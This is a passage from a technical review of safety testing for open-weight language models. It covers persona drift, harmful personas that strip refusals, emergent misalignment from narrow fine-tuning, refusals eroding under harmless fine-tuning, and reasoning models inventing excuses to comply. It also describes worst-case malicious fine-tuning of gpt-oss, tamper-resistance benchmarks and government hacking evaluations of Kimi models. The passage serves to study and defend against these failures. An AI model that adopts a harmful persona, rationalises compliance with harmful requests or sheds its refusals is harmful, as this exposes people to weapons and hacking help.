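The gap was at least 0.30 for 17 of the 23 models. It was 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and close to zero for Claude Opus 4.1. Drift was present at the earliest points measured and did not grow steadily, which is hard to explain by attention decay alone. Compaction, in which the software summarises a long session to save space, did not reliably reset the drift. The effect appeared in all 57 sessions of a repeat with the open-weight Qwen3-32B.

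The size of the effect is much less certain than its existence. When Ding and colleagues compared judges from five model families, the average gap for one model was positive under some judges and negative under others. The main session was a Claude transcript, so other companies' models may partly have been imitating Claude's style. The scoring also counts a stated preference for Python as drift, although such a preference is harmless and a developer who trained an opinionated character would welcome it.

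A reminder of about 78 tokens that the model is an AI without preferences of its own brought nearly all the models back to almost the maximum score. Its wording is close to the answer the judge rewarded. In a separate test of strict output formats, unrelated text with the same structure worked just as well. The reminder is short enough to be worth trying, but it seems to interrupt the conversation's style in general rather than repair a particular persona.

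### Whether a persona changes what the model refuses

Assigning a model a harmful character can remove most of its refusals. The three models that Lu and colleagues tested gave harmful answers to 0.5% to 4.5% of the harmful questions without a jailbreak, and to 65% to 89% when the prompt also assigned a persona likely to comply. The kind of character matters as well as its distance from the assistant. A demon gave more harmful answers than an angel, although both were about equally far from the assistant on the axis.

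Steering towards the assistant reduced harmful answers mostly by making the model suggest something harmless, such as a boycott instead of sabotage, while still engaging with the question. A test that counted only refusals would have missed most of this improvement.

Ordinary personas have a much smaller effect. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models personas defined by gender, race, religion or disability and measured false refusals on three text-classification tasks. Some personas raised the false refusal rate in some models, which could make a product worse for particular groups of users. But the effect shrank as models became more capable, and the choice of model and task mattered more than the persona. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that earlier work overestimated the effect of personas.

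Training a model to role-play can weaken its refusals too. *Beware of Your Po!* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on 95 roles raised the average role-play score from 19.62 to 27.32 but lowered the share of harmful requests refused. By contrast, Maiya and colleagues quote five character-trained Llama models that all declined to help with buying steroids, each in its own style, though this was only one request.

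Fine-tuning can also strengthen the link between a persona and its refusals. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) added a persona to a model's pretraining text. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, replacing persona-specific supervised fine-tuning with ordinary supervised fine-tuning raised the success rate of attacks from 13.9–19.4% to 35.1–43.7%. The pretraining therefore gave limited protection unless the later training used the same persona.

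#### Side effects of training against a trait

Developers can use persona vectors to keep fine-tuning from adding an unwanted trait. In preventative steering, they add the trait's vector to the model's activations during training and remove the vector afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training changes the weights less to produce it.

In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested how this steering affects refusals. They fine-tuned three models on data that teaches hallucination or sycophancy, with and without steering. The table compares the results without steering and at the strongest setting.

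| Model | Trait in the data | Successful attacks, no steering | Successful attacks, strongest steering | Trait score, strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Hallucination | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Hallucination | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Hallucination | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophancy | 8.2% | 11.9% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Sycophancy | 20% | 14% | 59.8% |
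| Qwen2.5 14B | Sycophancy | 48% | 48% | 76.4% |

Steering against hallucination changed refusals far more than it changed hallucination. Much of that change probably reversed damage from the hallucination data, which had made the models much easier to attack. The effect of steering against sycophancy depended on the test. For the larger Qwen model, it did not change how often HarmBench attacks succeeded, but it raised compliance with XSTest's unsafe prompts from 42% to 59%.

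General knowledge scores hardly moved, so checking them alone would not have revealed these changes. Each result comes from a single training run, so the small differences in sycophancy are unreliable, but the fall from 91.2% to 6.3% is not.

### When narrow fine-tuning changes the whole character

In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave dangerous advice in unrelated conversations, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Most of the effect disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course. The models had apparently learned something about the kind of character who would write such code for an unsuspecting user.

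*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this explanation. Its experiments identified a small set of directions that existed before fine-tuning and were common to harmful data from four unrelated subjects. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding them to a model that had received no harmful training produced misalignment of up to 45.4%. Removing them from the gradients had almost no effect, and editing the weights after fine-tuning did not remove the misalignment.

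Diluting the bad data is not a dependable defence either. Spreading a fixed amount of it over more subjects made the misalignment worse. *Knowingly Wrong* also cites work in which mixing in harmless data, or fine-tuning on harmless data later, hid the misalignment from general tests but left it intact on prompts that resembled the original training.

Fine-tuning may damage a model's ability to play characters at all. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) measured how consistently models answered when given the same persona repeatedly. In one model, consistency fell by about 35% after fine-tuning on insecure code, and by just as much after fine-tuning on secure code. The cause in that model seems to have been fine-tuning in general, not the harmful content.

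#### Predicting the spread

How far a trained persona spreads is often predictable. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports experiments that trained personas into five open models using questions from one subject, then measured how often the persona appeared there and in other subjects. The two rates often followed

Φ⁻¹(*q*) = *a* + *b* Φ⁻¹(*p*)

where *p* is the rate in the training subject, *q* is the rate in another subject, and Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into the matching position on a normal curve. The constants *a* and *b* come from earlier measurements. If *a* were −0.5 and *b* were 1, a persona that appeared in 84% of medical answers would appear in about 69% of the others. Unsafe personas spread less when the training changed only the deeper layers.

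A developer can also watch for a change of character during training. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, computed directions for seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and sycophancy, in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and calculated how far its average activation had moved along each direction:

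Δ*s* = (μ(now) − μ(before training)) · *d*

Here *d* is the direction for one trait. A small statistical model used the seven results to predict how often the language model would give misaligned answers. On 468 checkpoints from datasets outside its training data, the statistical model missed 1.8% of the dangerous ones (about four) and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones (about five).

Harmless fine-tuning also moved the models, so drift alone does not mean that a model is dangerous. Two Llama runs had drifted equally far along the main direction, but one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%. Comparing them on all seven traits distinguished the two. Nghiem and colleagues mostly used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and they warn that a monitor may need recalibration for other kinds of training. The monitor is best used to decide when to run slower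 tests of behaviour.

### A test plan for persona drift

Someone who has given an open-weight model a persona can combine these methods into a test that takes no special equipment:

1. **Write the questions.** Prepare about 25 questions that the persona should answer in a recognisable way, and add harmful requests and harmless lookalikes. Decide in advance which changes would count as a fault, since a new opinion about Python matters less than a lost refusal.
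2. **Record a baseline.** Ask each question several times in fresh conversations, with the exact system prompt, chat template and reasoning mode that users will get.
3. **Build long conversations.** Cover practical tasks, emotional disclosures, questions about the model itself and role-play. Save a copy after turns 1, 10, 25 and 50, ask the questions in the copies only, and repeat them after filler text of the same length.
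4. **Measure the change.** *SPASM* (2026) defines drift at turn *t* as the cosine distance between the current answer and the baseline answer, after software has turned both into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. Two fresh answers to the same question also differ, so subtract that ordinary distance. Have judges from at least two companies score the persona, and count refusals separately.
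5. **Try a remedy.** Insert a short reminder of the persona, and compare it with an equally long reminder about something else.
6. **Repeat after every fine-tuning run.** Use some prompts that resemble the new training data and some that have nothing to do with it, because a changed character may appear in only one of the two.

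## Checking whether refusals survive later changes

Fine-tuning can change both a model's refusals and its persona, and much of an open-weight model's fine-tuning happens after release. Yet Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that most technical reports on leading open-weight models give no results for altered copies. Anyone with modest technical skill can cheaply remove the refusals from today's open models.

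Many people also weaken refusals without meaning to. A hospital might fine-tune a model to summarise its records and not notice that the copy now explains how to poison someone. The hospital wants the model to keep refusing such requests, so it will test for the damage and repair it if it knows that tests and remedies exist. *SafeTune* (2026), which describes a software library for such tests, argues that whoever did the fine-tuning is usually best placed to measure and repair the damage, because it is in their copy, not the original. Someone who removes refusals on purpose won't do this, so the original developer has to find out before release what the model can do when it refuses nothing.

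### Losing refusals by accident

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made the broadest recent measurement in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They made 138 fine-tuned copies of eight chat models, using five datasets with no harmful content. Three datasets contained general instructions or coding requests with their answers, and the other two covered the narrow tasks of school mathematics and medical exam questions. They then sent each copy 288 harmful requests and counted refusals as weakened if compliance had risen by at least 10 percentage points, which happened in 84 of the 138 copies.

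The table covers the 120 copies made with LoRA, 15 for each model. The last two columns give the range of compliance rates with harmful requests.

| Model | Original compliance | Copies with weakened refusals | Compliance in those copies | Compliance in the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7% | 9 | 34.0–59.0% | 0.3–1.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.1% | 9 | 23.3–33.7% | 1.4–3.8% |
| Ministral 8B | 24.3% | 9 | 46.2–91.7% | 21.9–28.1% |
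| Gemma 3 12B | 7.3% | 4 | 18.1–23.6% | 1.7–15.3% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 1.0% | 10 | 11.8–47.6% | 0.3–8.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 1.4% | 7 | 13.2–35.8% | 0.7–11.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.1% | 9 | 13.2–21.9% | 0.3–1.0% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 0.7% | 9 | 11.1–21.9% | 0.3–2.8% |

The other 18 copies came from training all the weights of two of these models on the general datasets. All 18 had weakened refusals and complied with 41% to 84% of the harmful requests. Answers in this experiment were at most 128 tokens, so these percentages measure how often a copy started to help, not how useful its help would have been.

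The kind of training data mattered a great deal. Llama 3.1 still refused to explain how to rob a bank after training on mathematics problems, but began to plan the robbery after training on general instructions. One plausible reason is that general datasets teach a model to start answering any request, while a mathematics dataset teaches it to answer mathematics problems. In OLMo 2, however, the mathematics data raised compliance by 23 to 35 points.

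Chance also affected the results. Cao and colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset three times, changing only the random choices made during training. The three copies typically differed by 5 points in harmful compliance, and in one case by 26. A tester who has checked one copy therefore can't assume that another made the same way is equally safe.

Training on narrow tasks can also weaken refusals. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on school mathematics substantially weakened refusals in Llama 3.1 8B, the same model that kept them in Cao and colleagues' experiment. The training settings may explain the difference. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on seven narrow tasks and found that larger training steps usually improved task scores but weakened refusals more. A company that chooses its settings only for accuracy may therefore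 pick the ones that weaken refusals most.

Compression can change refusals without further training. Many people run quantised copies, which store each weight less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller machine. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites earlier findings that quantisation generally makes models less safe but can also make them refuse more.

#### What the model still recognises

A copy that answers harmful requests may have lost the ability to tell that they are harmful, or it may still recognise them and refuse less. To find out which, Cao and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations and scores how harmful a request looks. They trained it on each original model and applied it unchanged to the copies. They measured how well it separated the two kinds of request by

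*d*′ = (mean score for harmful requests − mean score for harmless requests) / standard deviation

and divided the *d*′ of each copy by that of the original model. A result of 1 means that fine-tuning did not reduce the separation.

At the last token of the request, the result was between 0.97 and 1.13 for every copy, including one that complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests. At the last token of the chat template, just before the answer begins, the median was 0.87 for copies that had kept their refusals and 0.38 for copies whose refusals had weakened. Fine-tuning seems to leave the model's recognition of harmful requests intact but weaken its effect on the answer. A probe can't prove this, because it shows what information the activations contain, not how the model uses it.

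Reasoning models behave in a similar way. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) tested models that had received further training in mathematics, science or code. Before this training, the models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of 313 harmful requests, compared with 60% to 95% afterwards. Answers counted as harmful if they scored at least 2 on a scale of 1 to 5, so some may have been only mildly harmful. When asked whether the same requests were safe, the reasoning models correctly called 95% to 99% of them unsafe, so asking a model to classify requests doesn't show whether it will refuse them.

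In 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, the reasoning trace contained an excuse for complying. One model, asked for a way to steal customers' card details, supposed that the user was a security professional testing a shop's defences, although the user hadn't said so. Yong and Bach then had the model rewrite such sentences until no excuse remained. The original sentences had moved the model's activations towards compliance, but the rewritten ones hardly moved them. This is good evidence that the excuses help cause the harmful answers, but many of those answers had no excuse in the trace, so something else must also contribute.

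By contrast, *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning with answers that a program can check improved mathematics and coding while preserving refusals. The paper's theory covers training with a penalty for moving far from the starting model, and this penalty may be why the refusals survived. But Yong and Bach found excuses in models trained only by reinforcement learning, so developers should not rely on the method alone to preserve refusals.

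### Mixing refusals into later training

The simplest remedy is to add safety examples to the new training data. Zhang and colleagues added one for every hundred task examples, first choosing them at random from two public datasets, BeaverTails and Aegis. The table shows the share of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer, averaged over three tests and seven tasks. "Selected" means the examples were chosen by their own method.

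| Safety examples added | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 19.1% | 78.8% |
| BeaverTails, random | 59.2% | 50.1% | 88.3% |
| BeaverTails, selected | 13.7% | 12.3% | 62.4% |
| Aegis, random | 7.5% | 13.8% | 37.8% |
| Aegis, selected | 4.3% | 4.6% | 30.0% |

Random examples from BeaverTails made all three models worse and nearly tripled Llama's rate of unsafe answers. Zhang and colleagues blame noisy examples in that dataset. Adding safety data without reading it could therefore do more harm than adding none.

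Their selection method looks for examples that teach the model something it doesn't already do. For each harmful request, it compares the refusal in the dataset with the model's own answer:

gap = *R*(refusal in the dataset) − *R*(model's own answer)

*R* measures how much closer an answer's activations are to those of known refusals than to those of known harmful answers. If the model already refuses a request, the gap is small and the example adds little, so the method keeps the examples with the largest gaps. A developer can approximate this by sending the model the harmful requests in a safety dataset and training only on those it answers. In a separate experiment, such examples preserved refusals better than ones the model already refused.

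The selected examples had another advantage: they were all refusals of harmful requests, while random sampling drew from the whole dataset. Another method that kept only refusals, and balanced them across subjects, cut Llama's rate with BeaverTails from 59.2% to 27.9%, so much of the benefit came from discarding bad examples. That rate was still higher than with no safety data. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025), which introduced this other method, had reported better results, with 150 examples reducing a harmfulness score from 2.37 to 1.19, compared with 1.48 for random examples.

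Accuracy on the new tasks generally changed by no more than about two percentage points. But when Zhang and colleagues varied the amount of safety data used alongside mathematics training, settings with fewer unsafe answers generally had more false refusals. Adding more Aegis examples sometimes increased unsafe answers.

Safety examples for reasoning models should include reasoning. Yong and Bach added 50 examples from STAR-1 to the 1,000 science and mathematics examples used for s1.1-7B, and retrained it from the same starting model. The new version refused more than 95% of harmful requests and kept its reasoning scores. About 37% of its safe responses still had an excuse for complying in the reasoning trace, but the model no longer acted on it. Training on STAR-1 alone had made other models refuse too many harmless prompts, so developers who try this should also count false refusals.

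The method in *RefusalGuard* restricts training updates that would disturb the activations involved in refusing. In fine-tuning on mathematics, it preserved refusals much better than ordinary training did, with competitive scores on the task. But all of these remedies require whoever does the fine-tuning to cooperate.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested what an attacker could do with gpt-oss before releasing it. Such testing is still rare, and Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported testing maliciously fine-tuned copies before release.

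OpenAI asked whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach the company's "High" threshold for either biological and chemical risk or cyber risk. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI also asked whether releasing the model would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models.

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They made a copy that refused almost nothing and kept its general ability, then trained further copies to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking. OpenAI did not release any of these copies.

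The comparison models were three open models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed o3, which the company had already judged below the threshold. The biology comparison used a version of o3 without refusals. Some tests also had scores from human experts.

One biology test requires written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The published gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered copy exceeded the experts' score of about 20%. Testing only the published model would have been misleading, because its score reflected refusals that an attacker would remove.

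The altered copy's other results were weaker. It scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests but below o3 on the rest, and it did not match experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

The extra training did little to improve hacking performance. The published model had never refused these tests, so removing refusals gained nothing. Its remaining failures were mostly in general skills such as managing time and using tools. Every version of gpt-oss performed no better than o3. On simulated computer networks, none of the models completed an attack without hints.

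OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached the threshold in either field. Another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most biology tests. Wallace and colleagues judged that the release might add a small amount of biological capability, and OpenAI went ahead with it.

The comparison was uneven because Wallace and colleagues did not give the other open models the same malicious training as gpt-oss. This probably exaggerated gpt-oss's lead, which makes the decision to release it look more cautious. But the researchers had limited training data and used simple tools, so a better-prepared attacker might get more from gpt-oss.

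Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge a weakness in comparing each release with existing models. If every new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, a series of acceptable releases can still end at a dangerous level. A developer therefore needs a fixed threshold as well as a comparison. Open models have also improved so much since August 2025 that a favourable result for gpt-oss is weak evidence about a model released now.

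### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If a developer can't stop people from removing refusals, it can try to limit the model's dangerous knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats.

O'Brien and colleagues filter documents in two stages. A program first flags documents that contain enough terms from a list, which fewer than one in ten do. A small classifier then selects which of the flagged documents to remove. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as the training. For their strictest model, they skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training data.

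The researchers measured the effect of filtering with questions about biology that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the original multiple-choice questions right, so they removed questions that models could answer by guesswork. They also made a second version of the test that presented each answer separately, without the alternatives. On this second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

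The filtered models also resisted relearning the removed knowledge during up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, more than ten times as much as earlier defences had withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's activations on harmful subjects.

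Filtering fails as a defence when someone supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and put the relevant summary in the prompt. The filtered models then answered well, as did the unfiltered model. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and supplied text.

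How much this matters depends on the user. O'Brien and colleagues note that people who can search for the right paper could also read it themselves, so the model may add little. But a novice may not understand the paper, and a model with a search tool could find and explain it. Casper and colleagues list as an open question how models that lack the relevant knowledge differ from models that have it when both can use search tools.

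Filtering has worked less well in a commercial model. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of several kinds of biology data for gpt-oss, but the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which had no such reduction. Halving is much weaker than removal because a model can still learn a fact from the remaining documents. A more precise filter may help, such as the one in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which removes single tokens instead of whole documents. According to a review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), this method preserved more useful ability and worked better as models grew.

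Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering training data can keep a model ignorant of a whole scientific field but does little about simple tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to answer harmful requests. They are unsure whether it would work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Filtering therefore can't make a model keep refusing, but it can limit the dangerous knowledge the model could share if it stopped.

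### Training refusals to resist tampering

Other defences are meant to protect the refusals themselves. In tamper-resistant training, the developer typically simulates later changes to the model and trains it to keep refusing after them. Researchers have proposed dozens of these methods, often with encouraging results, but each team chose its own tests.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) compared 21 open models, including five versions of Llama 3 8B with added defences, under nine kinds of alteration. They scored harmful answers from 0 to 1 and counted only altered copies that kept at least 90% of the original model's score on a general knowledge test. This excluded copies that complied with everything but had become too incompetent to help anyone.

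Every model could be altered to score above 0.74. The undefended Llama reached 0.88. The best defence, TAR, lowered this to about 0.76, but even before any tampering it cut the model's general knowledge score from about 0.45 to 0.18, and few people would choose to use a model that weak. Hossain and colleagues themselves also applied seven defences to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful.

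Some defences did help against weaker changes. CRL made almost no difference to deliberate tampering, but it lowered the average harm score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26. Booster cut Qwen3 8B's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 under a weakened attack but failed against the full one. Tamper-resistant training may therefore be more useful against accidents than against attackers. Developers considering it should check how strong the attacks in the original paper were before trusting the result.

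### Varying the wording of refusals

Varying how the example refusals begin requires far fewer resources. Repeated openings such as "I'm sorry" concentrate the refusal direction, and Labunets tested whether more variety makes refusals harder to remove. In the main experiment, Labunets trained copies of OLMo 2 1B to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions. The number of different first tokens in the example refusals ranged from one to 16 across the copies. Labunets compared the copies when each refused about 60% of the questions. An attack that exploits the concentration removed fewer refusals from the copies trained on more varied openings.

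The evidence is limited to one small model, a few dozen questions and one type of attack. In a related test, the model's own refusals varied much less than those in a training dataset, so varied examples may not produce equally varied behaviour. Labunets considers the method unlikely to be a complete defence, but it takes almost no extra work, so a developer who is already writing refusals can try it and measure the effect.

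### A before-and-after table

A tester can record the effects of later changes in the table below, using the same prompts and settings for every column. For fine-tuning, the tester should train at least three copies with different random seeds and enter both the average and the worst result.

The fourth row uses a measure from *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), the share of earlier refusals that turn into compliance:

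flip rate = (requests refused before and answered now) / (requests refused before)

Suppose the original model refused 90 of 100 harmful requests. The copy answers 18 of those 90 but refuses eight of the 10 that the original answered, so it refuses 80 in total. The refusal rate has fallen by only 10 points, but the flip rate is 18/90, or 20%. Reading those 18 answers will show whether they are concentrated in one dangerous subject.

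The last column is for a copy of the model without refusals, which only the original developer or a secure laboratory needs to test. The last two rows separate the knowledge stored in the model from what it can do with a document in the prompt. A dash marks a cell that needs no entry.

| Measure | Published model | After harmless fine-tuning | After compression | Worst-case copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
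| Compliance with plain harmful requests | | | | — |
| Compliance with disguised harmful requests | | | | — |
| Hedged compliance with harmful requests | | | | — |
| Flip rate | — | | | — |
| False refusals of harmless lookalikes | | | | — |
| Score on the new task | | | | — |
| General knowledge and reasoning | | | | |
| Hazardous knowledge, from memory | | | | |
| Hazardous knowledge, with a source in the prompt | | | | |

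## Deciding what to release and what deployers must add

A developer that has tested its model without refusals knows roughly the most harmful capabilities a release could make available. It can still choose how much to publish and when. Only the deployer can replace any safeguard the developer gives up.

### Four ways to release a model

A developer can publish the full weights at launch, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss after its worst-case tests. Users can then run and alter the model, and the developer keeps no control beyond the licence. Alibaba instead offered Qwen4-Max only through hosted access, which lets it monitor use, retrain the model or withdraw it.

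Moonshot AI has twice published weights after a delay. It launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. On 24 October, the *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced hosted access to the next model and promised its weights by 4 November. During each eleven-day delay, the developer could watch how people used the model, let outsiders test it and still cancel the release. But eleven days is little time for the developer to retrain a model or for companies to fix the software flaws the model might find.

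A developer can also release a model with some dangerous ability removed, as Moonshot tried to do with K3.1 Pro. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company noticed the model getting better at hacking as its post-training grew. Moonshot traced this to security-related text in the training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both for the open release and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

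Moonshot then measured the effect on an internal test of attacks on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released model solved 81.0%. The failure rate doubled, but the released model still did better on the test than Kimi K3.

| Release | What users gain | What the developer can still do | Main weakness |
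|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights at launch | Private use and freedom to alter the model | Enforce the licence | A mistake is permanent |
| Delayed weights | The same, after a wait | Test, repair or cancel until the release | The extra control ends on the release date |
| Hosted access only | Use without their own hardware | Monitor, filter, retrain, ban users, withdraw | Users depend on the developer and send it their data |
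| Reduced model | Private use of a less dangerous model | Enforce the licence and host a fuller version | Defenders lose the ability too, and further training may restore it |

### The benefits and risks of open weights

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for dangerous abilities, lists several benefits of open weights in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Organisations can run a model privately, adapt it to a task and rely on a version that no provider can change or retire. Some safety research also needs the weights, because researchers could not have measured refusal directions or persona vectors through an ordinary API.

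Open models can be much cheaper too. AISI estimated that one long hacking test cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model got less far in the test, so these costs are not for equal work. On tasks that DeepSeek V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both always solved, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. The saving helps attackers as much as it helps small companies check their software.

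Supporters of open weights also want to avoid depending on a few companies. Wright (2026), in *AI's ‘Abliteration’ Problem Is Bigger Than China*, describes an open letter that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, published in July 2026 after reports that the US government might ban domestic use of Chinese open models. Huang argued that open weights let startups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without training their own or paying the leading companies' prices for every task. Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face endorsed the letter, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not. Both sides have money at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, while Anthropic and OpenAI earn most of their revenue from closed ones.

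Huang also argued that safeguards improve when more researchers can study a model. More researchers could plausibly find more flaws, but fixing them is harder because people who want a flaw can keep the old version after the developer publishes a corrected one.

The main argument against open release is that the developer cannot recall the model or see what people do with it. Wright reports that over eight months Anthropic detected several attempts to use Claude to develop biological weapons and software for conventional weapons such as guided rockets. Anthropic could detect them only because the requests passed through its servers.

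### Testing Kimi K3 before the weights came out

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested the hosted version of Kimi K3. CAISI (2026) published the results on 23 July, a week after the launch and four days before the planned release of the weights.

ExploitBench measured how far a model could get in turning a known flaw into an attack that takes control of the target. It used 41 flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the most capable open model at hacking in June. Kimi never ran code of its choice on the target, while the best models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

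The other test used a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, the testers had given the model initial access, and nothing penalised it for setting off alarms. The result suggests that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access, but it is weaker evidence about well-defended ones.

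Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work. The two agencies switched off the filters on the American closed models for the comparison, to measure their full ability. A criminal could therefore use every ability Kimi K3 showed in the test, but might get much less from the public version of a stronger closed model.

Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence, as TechInformed reports, and stronger refusals would have offered little protection after that.

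The next release, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was considerably more capable. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger security, though neither completed the hardest one. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June, so the gap between open and closed models was still within the four to seven months that AISI had estimated in July. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks. Martin (2026) reported in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that each successful attack cost about $42.

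These results complicate Moonshot's reason for releasing the model. The company had promised not to publish weights that advance the frontier of hacking ability, and said that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. AISI's tests are consistent with the promise, because Mythos 5 already had similar ability. But Anthropic restricts access to Mythos 5, while anyone with enough hardware can run K3.1 Pro. Developers who make such promises should therefore consider who can already use an ability, as well as whether some model has it.

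AISI treats the months by which open models lag behind closed ones as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use that time to find and fix flaws before an open model can exploit them. This works only if defenders get access and fix the flaws in time, which is harder for a small hospital than for a bank.

### How much harm a model adds

The harm a release adds is the difference between the harm people can do with the model and without it. A common objection to strict refusals is that dangerous instructions are already online, so a model that repeats them adds no harm. If so, refusing mainly inconveniences people with honest reasons to ask.

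Some terrorism researchers expect AI to make attackers more efficient but not to give them new capabilities, because terrorists have usually preferred cheap, simple and familiar tools. But an open-weight model without refusals may itself become such a tool, since it is cheap to use, needs no account and leaves no record with a provider.

Tech Against Terrorism tested the objection that models only repeat what a search finds by comparing their answers with what a competent person could gather from the web in a similar time. Of the 27 models, 15 gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond the public information, which is evidence against the objection. However, one such answer was enough for a model to count, and nobody tested whether people could carry out an attack with the answers. A trial could measure the added harm more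 directly by giving some people a model and others only a search engine, then comparing their work on a safe substitute task.

Unlike a web page, a model can also explain a confusing step, correct a mistake and keep encouraging someone who is having doubts. Each of these may help only a little, but the help can add up over a long conversation.

The comparison with a search engine is weakest for hacking, because an agent can carry out an attack that a search would only describe. Someone who could not follow the description may still be able to start the agent. For fiction and political writing, a model usually adds almost no danger, so refusals there prevent little harm.

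The answer also depends on which models a new one is compared with. Moonshot compared K3.1 Pro with closed models, while OpenAI compared gpt-oss mainly with other open ones. Developers should report both comparisons, because a model may add little to what existing models can do and still add a great deal to what people can run without supervision.

Decisions about release should also count the benefits to defenders. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations inspect old software that rarely gets a security review. A model that finds flaws can reduce harm overall if owners fix them quickly, or increase it if attackers exploit them first. The outcome therefore depends partly on how fast people install fixes, which refusal tests don't measure.

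### Safeguards a deployer can add

Anyone who offers an open-weight model to the public can rebuild many of the safeguards that a closed model's developer provides. A guard model can check the request, the answer or both. If it checks only requests, it can miss a harmless-looking question that leads to a dangerous answer, but checking only answers wastes the computing power used to generate those it blocks. With a reasoning model, the deployer also has to hide or check the reasoning trace.

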